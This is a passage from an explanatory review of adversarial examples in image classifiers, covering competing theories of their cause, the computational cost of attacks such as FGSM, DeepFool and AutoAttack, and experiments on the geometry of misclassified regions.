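Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, later studied input size using pictures that contain real extra detail at higher resolution. They used large photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that a network had to sort by the program that made them. They shrank each picture to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, most of them with some defence against attack. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel that an attack needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

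From the smallest size to the largest, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. Its square root, the typical change to a pixel, shrank by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 4.6, while the number of pixels grew 39-fold. The change per pixel would not have shrunk at all if the ratio of shift to score were constant, and would have shrunk 39-fold, as εmn implies, if the mean weight and the gap in score had stayed the same. The measured shrinkage lies between the two, closer to none.

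Larger images do seem to make a network easier to fool, but by much less than the simplest linear argument implies. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of many dimensions, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from the data rather than the model. On their account, a photograph of a cat contains not only ears and whiskers but also patterns that people ignore or never notice. These patterns help to tell cats from other things, even in photographs the network wasn't trained on. They call them non-robust features because a small perturbation can reverse them. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that predicts the label,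 so an attacker can fool it by adding another class's non-robust features to the picture.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, who favour a different explanation, describe a simplified version of the main experiment in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). It uses two classes, cats and guacamole. One first trains a network on ordinary labelled photographs and uses it to turn every training image into an adversarial example of the opposite class. One then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images alone, using the first network's wrong labels. Every picture that looks like a cat is now labelled "guacamole", and vice versa. Yet the new network labels a large share of unaltered cat photographs as cats.

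The visible content of every training image pointed to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from it would have done worse than chance on ordinary photographs, so the new network must have learned from the perturbations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pockets are accidents of one network. If the perturbations had only pushed each image into a random pocket in the first network, they would have contained nothing to help a second network recognise a cat in an unaltered photograph. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the training can work even with images that start as random noise and are altered until the first network confidently assigns them to a class.

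If a perturbation works by adding a pattern, the same pattern should work on many images, and adding more of it should keep the image in the wrong class. That fits a broad region better than scattered points, although the account does not describe the shape of the misclassified regions. Shamir and colleagues object that it is unclear what makes one feature more fragile than another.

### The dimpled manifold

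Shamir and colleagues' own model starts from the observation that natural images lie on or near the image manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and rebuilds it, can use a list ten to a hundred times shorter than the original and still produce a picture that looks much the same. The decision boundary runs through the whole input space, but training tests it only on the manifold.

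According to the model, training has two phases. In the first, called clinging, the decision boundary quickly moves very close to the manifold almost everywhere. In the second, it slowly develops shallow dimples, bending below the training images of one class and above those of the other. Shallow dimples are enough to classify these images with high confidence because the network's confidence changes steeply at right angles to the manifold.

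A cat photograph then sits a tiny distance above the boundary, and an adversarial perturbation moves it straight down to the other side. Pictures of guacamole lie far away along the manifold. The perturbation does not move the photograph towards them, so it looks like noise and not like guacamole. Above and below the manifold are "vast half-spaces of pseudo-images" that the network assigns to one class or the other. This is similar to Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, but the boundary is curved and there is an account of how training produces it.

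Shamir and colleagues could observe both phases directly in small artificial problems with two or three dimensions. With CIFAR-10 they could only measure the average distance from the test images to the boundary. This distance fell rapidly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated without falling further, as the model predicts. But it was small from the start, so the measurement could show little of the clinging phase.

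In their more informative experiment, they approximated the manifold around an image with an autoencoder and attacked the image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the result within the budget. They then split the perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part came close to changing the label on its own. The part along the manifold barely affected the scores, but it made visual sense. When the attack turned an 8 into a 2, for instance, this part began to open the two loops of the 8. Attacks restricted to the manifold needed much larger perturbations. These results depend on how well the autoencoder captures the true manifold, which nobody knows exactly.

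The model also offers another explanation of the experiment with wrong labels. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance d below the cats. The attack moves each cat down by 2d, to d below the boundary, and it gets the label "guacamole". The second network must put its boundary above these relabelled images. If it leaves the same gap, its boundary ends up a distance d below the original cats, exactly where the first network had it. Shamir and colleagues consider this explanation simpler than fragile features but compatible with it, since the fragile features could lie in the directions at right angles to the manifold. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why adversarial examples made for one network so often fool another.

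### Features that share neurons

The most recent accounts propose a cause inside the network. A layer with a few hundred neurons may need to represent thousands of features, such as fur, wheels or a particular texture. It can do so by giving each feature its own direction in the space of the neurons' activity, but the directions cannot all be perpendicular because there are more features than neurons. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and it means that activating one feature also slightly activates others.

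On a natural image few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can produce combinations of features that natural images never do. Suppose the feature the attacker wants to switch on has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the perturbation raises each of those by 0.05. Together they raise the target feature by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. This is the same sum that gives εmn, with features in place of pixels and overlaps in place of weights.

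Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small models to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the models packed in more of them and became more vulnerable, apart from one dip in vulnerability where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Conversely, training the models on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

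In ResNet18, a real image network, they could neither control superposition nor measure it directly. As a proxy, they used the error of a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The error was lower for more robust versions of the network. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as interference would, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

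Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. They built a linear network that must pass evidence about many classes through fewer dimensions than there are classes, and calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between the class directions. PGD, which does not use the theory, found almost the same perturbation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. That network was also linear, so the result supports Tanay and Griffin's point that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples.

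The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, and narrowed the layer before the final scores. They used the overlaps to predict how strongly each attack would push the classes other than its source and target, and compared the predictions with the measured effects. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded in the wider networks, so interference in that layer cannot fully explain them. The two-dimensional networks were also poor classifiers, with an accuracy of 58.7% compared with 89.3%. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the measurements on deep networks are correlations and concern the final layer, not features deeper inside.

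In the linear network, the best perturbation for turning one class into another depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image of the class. The region beyond the boundary is again everything on one side of a flat surface.

### Common ground and a disagreement about weight decay

Each of these accounts attributes the short distance to the boundary to a systematic cause, whether the size and angle of the weights, patterns in the data, the manifold of natural images or overlapping features. The accounts that specify a geometry imply a wide region that an attacker enters by moving far enough in a suitable direction, and the fragile-features account is easily compatible with such a region. None of them requires errors to be scattered like the rational numbers. However, the geometry is exact only for linear classifiers, and applying it to deep networks is an extrapolation.

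These accounts disagree about whether better training could remove the vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin called it a symptom of overfitting, but were unsure whether deep networks could be regularised well enough to cure it. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network that gives up its fragile features also loses information that predicts the label. Gorton and Lewis expect a similar loss, because a network that stops packing features together can represent fewer of them.

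The accounts can lead to different predictions about weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small during training. Weight decay should help if the overfitting account is right. It did help Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, but only when the penalty applied directly to pixel values. It no longer prevented strong adversarial examples once they rescaled the inputs in standard ways. Stevinson and colleagues suspect that weight decay can do harm, though they did not show that it made networks easier to fool. As they increased it, the number of dimensions their vision transformers used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

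Li and colleagues varied the weight decay of small MNIST networks to weaken their linearity. Under attack, the networks' accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, and only their confidence differed clearly. But smaller weights do not make a linear function less linear. Halving every weight in a linear classifier, along with the constant b, halves both the original score and the attacker's shift to it, so the classifier becomes less confident but its boundary does not move.

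## How much computation it takes to find an adversarial example

If adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, a single long step along the gradient should usually miss them. Two early attacks make a good test of this prediction because they use very different amounts of computation. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 can use thousands of gradients on a single image, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of 2014 uses one.

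### The L-BFGS attack, step by step

Szegedy and colleagues first chose a wrong label l for an image x, such as "ostrich". They then looked for the shortest perturbation r that would make the network output that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

The second condition only keeps the pixels within the range from black to white. The first is awkward, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope for an optimiser to follow. The attack therefore swaps that condition for a penalty and minimises

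c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is low when the network is confident that the picture shows an l. The constant c is the price of distortion. With a very high price, the cheapest option is to leave the image alone, and the attack fails. With a price near zero, the optimiser can distort the image as much as it likes, and the attack succeeds with a perturbation that is larger than necessary. The smallest successful perturbation comes from the highest price at which the network still outputs l. (The paper asks for the lowest such c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead.)

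Each value of c requires solving a separate optimisation problem. L-BFGS, a standard numerical method, does this by repeatedly computing the gradient, using the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, and taking a step. For a convex loss, which has a single valley, the whole procedure would find the shortest perturbation exactly. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so Szegedy and colleagues regarded their results as approximations.

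Tabacof and Valle published their version of the search in full, so we can count the computation it takes. Their constant C multiplies the loss, so raising it makes the attack more forceful. The program starts from a tiny value of C, then repeatedly doubles it and solves the problem until the network outputs the chosen label. It then bisects, repeatedly trying the midpoint between the highest C that has failed and the lowest that has succeeded, until the gap between them is smaller than the starting value. Each solve starts from the previous solution to save time and runs for up to 150 iterations.

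Suppose the starting value is 0.01 and the attack first succeeds at 0.64. Reaching that value takes six doublings, and bringing the gap below 0.01 takes seven bisections, for a total of 13 solves. With five to nine doublings, the total would be 11 to 19 solves. If every solve ran to the limit of 150 iterations, with at least one gradient per iteration, one image would take roughly 1,650 to 2,850 gradients, though solves that begin from a good starting point probably stop well short of the limit.

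All this computation produces one image for one chosen label. Finding the wrong label that needs the least distortion would require repeating the search for every class. Tabacof and Valle thought that would take too much computation on ImageNet, so they picked the target labels at random.

### One gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from the linear argument, and it fits on one line:

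x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. If the gradient for three pixels is 0.5, −0.02 and 0.1, and ε is 0.25, the method adds 0.25 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 0.25 from the second. It needs one forward and one backward pass, with no constant to tune for each image, no target label, and no check that the step worked.

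Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results on test images:

| Dataset and network | ε (ℓ∞) | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, softmax classifier without hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The two budgets are on different scales. MNIST values run from 0 to 1, and nearly every pixel is close to 0 (no ink) or 1 (ink). Goodfellow and colleagues therefore thought it fair to expect a classifier to cope with a shift of 0.25, and people can still read the digits easily. They had preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images to give the values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the budget of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the range from black to white.

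"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives a demonstration for ImageNet but no error rate. With ε at 0.007, which is one grey level in GoogLeNet's input, the network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, although the altered photograph looked the same as the original. Rotating an image slightly towards the gradient, with both treated as vectors, also reliably produced adversarial examples, so the success did not depend on taking the signs of the gradient.

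FGSM takes less computation than the L-BFGS attack but distorts the image more. The L-BFGS attack needed a root-mean-square change of roughly 0.06 per pixel to fool small networks on MNIST. FGSM at 0.25 changes every pixel by about four times that amount, for an ℓ2 distance of 7 instead of about 1.7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, because FGSM limits the largest change to any pixel, while the L-BFGS attack keeps the ℓ2 distance small. Tabacof and Valle found that L-BFGS changes a few pixels much more than the rest, so the gap in ℓ∞ should be narrower than fourfold.

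### Measured running times

A year later, a third attack proved at least as accurate as the L-BFGS attack, at a cost much nearer to FGSM's. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treated the network as if it were linear around the image and calculated where the boundary would be if that were true. For two classes and a score f that changes sign at the boundary, the shortest way there is

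r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

If the score is 0.9 and the gradient has length 3, for instance, the boundary should be 0.9/3 = 0.3 away. DeepFool moves to the predicted point, recalculates the gradient there and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it makes this estimate for each rival class and moves toward the nearest boundary. Because this process tends to end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% at the end so that the image crosses it.

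Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. The slope at the original image must therefore predict the distance to the boundary fairly well. They also timed the three attacks, per image:

| Network and dataset | FGSM | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20 ms | 110 ms | over 4 s |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10 ms | 50 ms | over 2 s |
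| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 50 ms | 220 ms | over 7 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 180 ms | 1,100 ms | over 50 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 50 ms | 510 ms | no figure |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 80 ms | 800 ms | no figure |

The ImageNet times come from a graphics card and the others from a 2015 laptop. The L-BFGS attack took at least 140 to 280 times as long as FGSM. The count of gradients would allow a larger ratio, but these times are only lower bounds. Even L-BFGS took only seconds or minutes on a laptop, far less time than blind sampling would need to find a target that a random change hits once in 10<sup>236</sup> tries.

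DeepFool's perturbations were slightly shorter than those of the L-BFGS attack on all four networks where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran both. FGSM's were 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 13 to 25 times as long on ImageNet. In ℓ∞, the norm FGSM was designed for, its perturbations were only about 2 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Part of this remaining gap comes from the test itself, because FGSM had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, whereas DeepFool could make each perturbation only as large as that image required.

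### More steps, and attacks without gradients

Most later attacks repeat the gradient step. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes the main ones. The basic iterative method takes many small FGSM steps and clips the result after each so that it stays within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from several random starting points. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so 20 steps take 40 passes. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the 2013 approach of adding a penalty and searching over its constant. It is powerful but often much slower than the others.

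*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of such attacks and scored each by how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any of them had found. A score of 100% would mean that it always matched the best. On five CIFAR-10 models, with perturbations measured in ℓ∞, FGSM scored 62.9% with 60 passes per image. Nearly all of those passes were used to try different values of ε. Twenty were backward passes, but one would in principle have been enough, because the gradient at the original image never changes. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size scored 97.5%, but it used about 1,530 passes and took 90 times as long. FGSM still found an adversarial example for 97.6% of the images when it could use any ε, so the longer searches mainly find examples closer to the original image.

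Some attackers can only submit images and read the model's outputs. *Adversarial Examples: Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), describes an attack called ZOO that needs only the class probabilities. ZOO submits the image with one pixel value slightly raised, then with the same value slightly lowered, and estimates the slope from the difference in the results. Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per pixel value, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 301,056 for an ImageNet photograph. ZOO avoids most of these queries by updating randomly chosen pixels as it goes, and it performed about as well as the Carlini-Wagner attack.

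Another method, SPSA, estimates the slope along random directions that change many pixels together. The one-pixel attack keeps a population of candidate changes, each to a single pixel, and combines them to make new ones, without estimating a slope. According to the survey, it fooled networks on about 71% of CIFAR-10 images. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) described the gradient attacks of the time as fast but brittle, and attacks that used only the model's outputs as fairly reliable but slow.

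### What a robustness evaluation costs in 2026

Researchers need more than one gradient computation to test a defence, because a weak attack would make the defence look better than it is. The usual test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) combines AutoAttack with PGD runs of 10, 20 and 50 steps.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted the forward and backward passes that AutoAttack uses per image on 30 defended models. For CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the count ranged from 183, for a model with a robust accuracy of zero, to 6,691, for one that still classified 67.8% of the images correctly under attack. At those rates, attacking 10,000 test images would take about 2 million passes for the first model and 67 million for the second.

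For these models, the total number of passes is close to 200 per image tested, plus another 9,600 for every image that survives all four attacks. A single run of 100 steps, AutoAttack's default, takes 200 passes, so most of the images that don't survive seem to fall to the first attack. Nearly all the computation in testing a good defence therefore goes to images for which the test finds no adversarial example.

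Researchers with little computing power scale down their tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, dropped one of the four attacks and cut the steps from 100 to 40. It argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within fewer steps, and that extra steps seldom change the result for the others. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack named BETA ran 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average and estimated robustness just as well.

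Plain PGD takes very little time on current hardware. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), a 20-step evaluation of a CIFAR-10 network took 36 seconds for 500 images and 57 seconds for 2,500, on one GH200 processor. The 2,000 additional images took about a hundredth of a second each.

### From the cost of a search to the shape of the target

FGSM needs little computation, but that alone is not strong evidence for the linear explanation. A gradient search would also find a tiny pocket quickly if the loss rose steadily towards it.

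The amount of computation also depends on the searcher's access to the network. For the same digit and the same network, finding the gradient takes one backward pass with access to the weights and 1,568 queries without it. The misclassified region is the same in both cases, so its size cannot explain the difference.

The L-BFGS attack and DeepFool could succeed even if adversarial examples lay in small pockets, because both recalculate their direction and adjust their step length as they go. Both search for the nearest edge of the region, so we learn almost nothing from them about what lies behind it. Only DeepFool's final 2% is designed to go past the boundary.

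FGSM is more informative because it computes a direction once for each image and moves the same distance for every image, without any later correction. Suppose each image had one pocket 0.01 wide along this direction, at a random distance between 0 and 0.5. A step of 0.25 would then land inside the pocket for about 2% of images, but the maxout network misclassified 89.4%. Such narrow pockets could produce that rate only if most of them happened to lie at about the same distance, and there is no reason they should.

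DeepFool's measurements also suggest that adversarial examples do not lie in narrow pockets. For the fully connected MNIST network, the nearest boundary was on average 0.04 away in ℓ∞, as a fraction of the image's largest value, and the FGSM step that fooled the network on 90% of the digits was 0.11. A typical digit was therefore still misclassified after moving nearly three times as far as necessary. The comparison is rough because the two attacks move in slightly different directions, but a pocket that began at 0.04 and ended at 0.05 would not give this result.

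If each line contained many small pockets of errors instead of one long stretch, the pockets would have to cover about nine-tenths of the possible landing points to explain the error rates. Errors would therefore not be rare along the line.

The direction does not have to be exact either. Taking the sign of each entry in the gradient discards its size. If the entries follow a bell curve, the resulting direction is about 37° away from the gradient. A step that far off course would miss a thin spike of errors pointing along the gradient. This is indirect evidence that the region of errors has some width, but a single step per image can't show how wide it is.

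A change of 0.25 is large, so the MNIST results are compatible with pockets close to the image, where the L-BFGS attack found its examples, and broad regions only further out. The panda is a single photograph, so it doesn't rule this out either. The CIFAR-10 results in the DeepFool paper are much harder to reconcile with this picture. One FGSM step fooled two networks on 90% of the images with an ℓ∞ change of only 2.4% and 2.8% of the image's largest value. These steps are two to three times as long as DeepFool's, but they are still small.

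The blind step sometimes fails, which counts against the simplest version of the linear view. If the boundary were flat, a long enough step in a suitable direction would always cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the network on every image even with a very large ε, and its failure on 2.4% of images in AttackBench fits that observation, so real boundaries must bend somewhere. In some defended models, the gradient is a poor guide, so FGSM fails even though adversarial examples remain nearby.

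The large amount of computation needed to test the best defences in 2026 is not evidence for the rare-pocket hypothesis, because AutoAttack runs about 9,800 passes on every image that survives, whether the ball around it contains no adversarial example or one that all four attacks missed.

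## Whether adversarial examples are isolated or fill wide regions

One-step attacks test only one point per image. Researchers have tested many points around the same image to measure how far a misclassified region extends and how wide it is. They have chosen these points along lines, by adding random noise, along sets of perpendicular directions, and inside random slices of the input space.

### Along a line and in a cloud of noise

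Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, using a wide range of positive and negative values of ε, and recorded a maxout network's scores for all ten classes. The scores changed almost linearly with ε, with occasional bends. The network classified the image correctly only close to the original and misclassified it over long unbroken ranges of ε beyond that. If adversarial examples lay in rare pockets, the correct label should soon have returned.

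The plot covers only one digit, one network and one line. The picture is no longer a readable digit towards the ends of the line, so only the part near the original is relevant to adversarial examples. A line also has no width, so the plot would look the same whether the errors filled half the space or only a thin sheet that happened to contain the line.

Tabacof and Valle used random noise to test how wide adversarial regions are. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three models: a linear classifier on MNIST, a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a large ImageNet network. They made 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level and counted how many kept the adversarial label. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the adversarial distortion.

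Noise had to be considerably stronger than this distortion before all the copies fell outside the adversarial region, especially on ImageNet. When the two are equally strong, a noisy copy is about as far from the adversarial image as the original is. If the misclassified region were a ball around the adversarial image with a radius smaller than that distance, every copy would fall outside it.

The original images kept their labels even more often, and Tabacof and Valle concluded that adversarial regions are less well behaved than correct ones. But the comparison favours the originals. The L-BFGS attack searches for the smallest distortion that works, so the adversarial image tends to end up just past the decision boundary, while the original is almost the full length of the distortion away from it.

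Suppose the boundary is flat and the adversarial image lies beyond it by 1% of the distortion's length. With MNIST's 784 pixels, noise as strong as the distortion would send about 39% of the noisy copies back across. With OverFeat's 146,523 input values, it would send back fewer than one in 10,000, because a random change in so many dimensions hardly moves the image towards the boundary. A flat boundary could explain why the originals were more stable and why the adversarial regions seemed sturdier on ImageNet than on MNIST.

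The averages hide large differences between images. On ImageNet, nearly every image either kept its label in all 100 copies or lost it in all of them, so modest noise was enough to change the label of some adversarial images. The 125 ImageNet cases come from only 25 photographs, each with five target labels.

### Counting perpendicular directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of the same image would each fool a network. This number indicates how much choice an attacker has, which random noise can't show. The space spanned by these perturbations is called an adversarial subspace.

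Their method rests on a lemma about perpendicular directions. The diagonal of a cube makes the same angle with each of the three edges that meet at its end, and the cosine of that angle is 1/√3, or about 0.58. More generally, if k perpendicular directions have cosines c₁ to c<sub>k</sub> with the gradient, Pythagoras' theorem gives

c₁² + c₂² + … + c<sub>k</sub>² ≤ 1.

If each cosine is at least α, then kα² ≤ 1, so there are at most ⌊1/α²⌋ such directions (1/α² rounded down), and never more than the number of dimensions. Rotating the axes until the gradient lies along the diagonal of k of them, as in the cube, always reaches this limit.

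If a flat boundary lies at distance D and the attacker's ℓ2 budget is 5D, a step of length 5D reaches the boundary when its cosine with the gradient is at least 1/5. So there are 25 mutually perpendicular directions that work, each about 78° from the gradient. With a budget of 10D, there would be 100.

Tramèr and colleagues worked with the loss instead of the distance. A perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ε‖g‖ times its cosine with the gradient g. To raise the loss by γ, the cosine must be at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖). (The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would mean that a larger budget gives fewer directions.)

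On a fully connected MNIST network with an ℓ2 budget of 5, they found 44.28 perpendicular directions per digit on average, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. They then combined the perturbations at random, again with length 5, and 99% of the combinations fooled the first network. Separate pockets at the end of each direction would not produce this, because most combinations would land between them. (On a flat boundary, it requires combinations with positive weights, since reversing a perturbation moves the digit away from the boundary.)

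The figure of 44 depends on how far the budget extends past the boundary, so it is not the dimension of the misclassified region. The region beyond a flat boundary in MNIST's input space has all 784 dimensions, whatever the budget. Here the budget extended far past the boundary. On a similar network, the average distance to the boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, about a third of the budget.

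A flat boundary at a distance of 1.64 would allow only nine directions, well short of 44. Part of the gap may come from averaging, because the count rises with the inverse square of the distance and a few very vulnerable digits can raise the mean. Another likely cause is that Tramèr and colleagues clipped every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 after adding a perturbation. Since most MNIST pixels are at 0, clipping removes much of the perturbation and changes the direction of the rest. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) later checked 100 digits in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* and found that no pair of clipped perturbations was still exactly perpendicular.

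The count also varies with the network and the search method. A convolutional network had 15.18 directions on average, and random combinations of them fooled it 80% of the time. On the fully connected network, a method that searched only the region of input space where the network is exactly linear found an average of 2.58 directions. For a deeper network, the corresponding region contained no adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size for any digit tested, although the gradient step always found one outside it. A method that also used the curvature of the loss found a single direction.

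Tramèr and colleagues avoided the clipping problem in an experiment with a malware detector that reads 1,000 yes-or-no features of an Android program. They changed separate groups of at most ten features, so the perturbations were necessarily perpendicular. At least one group fooled the detector for 89% of the programs, and the average was 42 groups. Flipping ten features at random did not raise the error rate. The count is sound, although they did not check that every altered program still worked as before.

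### Attacks confined to a random slice

Another way to measure a region of errors is to restrict the attacker to a random part of the input space. Suppose an image has one ball-shaped pocket of errors near it, and the attacker may change only a random tenth of the dimensions. In a space with as many dimensions as ImageNet's, the closest the attacker can get to the pocket's centre is almost always about 95% of the distance from the image to the centre. The attacker can therefore reach the pocket only if its radius is at least that large, which would make it a wide region that nearly touches the image.

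A flat boundary is much harder to miss. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, show that a random slice with k of d dimensions captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. A slice with 1% of the dimensions therefore captures about a tenth of it, and an attacker confined to that slice needs roughly ten times the ℓ2 budget of an unrestricted attacker to reach the boundary. They prove a similar result for curved boundaries, provided that the gradient is strong at most points and changes slowly between them. If the boundary is flat and the slice is perpendicular to the gradient, the attacker cannot reach the boundary with any budget.

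Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested this on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they ran PGD within a new random slice of the input space. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack's success fell markedly only when the slice had less than about 10% of the input space's dimensions.

They also found that success depended almost entirely on ε × k/d under an ℓ∞ budget and on ε × √(k/d) under an ℓ2 budget. To succeed as often as an attacker who can change every pixel value, one who can change only a random 1% of them needs 100 times the ℓ∞ budget or 10 times the ℓ2 budget. A linear classifier follows the same rule, because under an ℓ∞ budget a random 1% of the pixel values provides about 1% of the total shift in its score.

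This is good evidence against isolated pockets, because the slices were random and not chosen by the attacker. Pockets could explain the result only if each image had so many around it that nearly every slice intersected one. Dohmatob and colleagues cite a practical case, the SimBA attack, which succeeded on more than 98.6% of ImageNet photographs while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000.

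Godfrey and colleagues measured only average success, so individual images could behave quite differently from their rule. They also counted images that the network misclassified without any attack, and their ImageNet network was wrong on about 27% of the validation photographs. The rule held less well when the budget limited the total size of the changes (the ℓ1 norm).

### Fifty directions around each photograph

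Paiton and colleagues made a more careful count of perpendicular directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. The search kept the pixels in range, so they did not need to clip anything afterwards. They stopped the search at 50 directions, and it reached that number for every image.

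They compared networks with ordinary training to networks with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training. The table shows how many of the 100 images each network still classified correctly at a given perturbation length.

| ℓ2 length | Ordinary network, first direction | Ordinary network, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
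|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Paiton and colleagues multiply these shares by each network's accuracy on clean images. At a length of 0.5, this gives the adversarially trained network an accuracy of 65.4% in the first direction and 87.2% in the tenth. The ordinary network's accuracy is 0% in each of the first ten. A change of length 0.5 typically shifts each value by about 2.3 grey levels, so each of ten very slight, perpendicular changes makes the ordinary network misclassify every image tested.

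If the boundary were a single flat surface, this search would find only one direction. The shortest way to a flat surface is straight towards it, and every direction perpendicular to that runs parallel to the surface and never meets it. The 50 directions therefore show that the boundary bends round the image, or that the image has boundaries with several other classes nearby. Tramèr and colleagues could find many directions even on a flat boundary, because they tilted all their perturbations partly towards the gradient.

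Paiton and colleagues then checked the space between the directions. In each subspace, they drew 100 random directions and measured the distance to the boundary along each. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, although for some images the boundary was much further away between two directions than along either. They conclude that the result "contradicts hypotheses that adversarial examples are isolated", and attribute that idea to the 2013 paper.

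The random directions are weaker evidence for this than the 50 chosen ones, because Paiton and colleagues left out every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the valid range of pixel values. For the ordinary network, this could have excluded up to 60% of the directions. The boundary is close in many directions within the subspace, but not all.

They also measured the boundary's curvature for 50 of the images. At every point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Near images, the ordinary network's boundary curved away from the image on average, and adversarial training made the boundary flatter. Curvature was stronger within the adversarial subspaces than in random ones. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier found, in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), that the boundary was almost flat in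 most directions and clearly curved in a few. Paiton and colleagues dispute the curvature formula that some members of that group used in later work, but the two sets of findings broadly agree.

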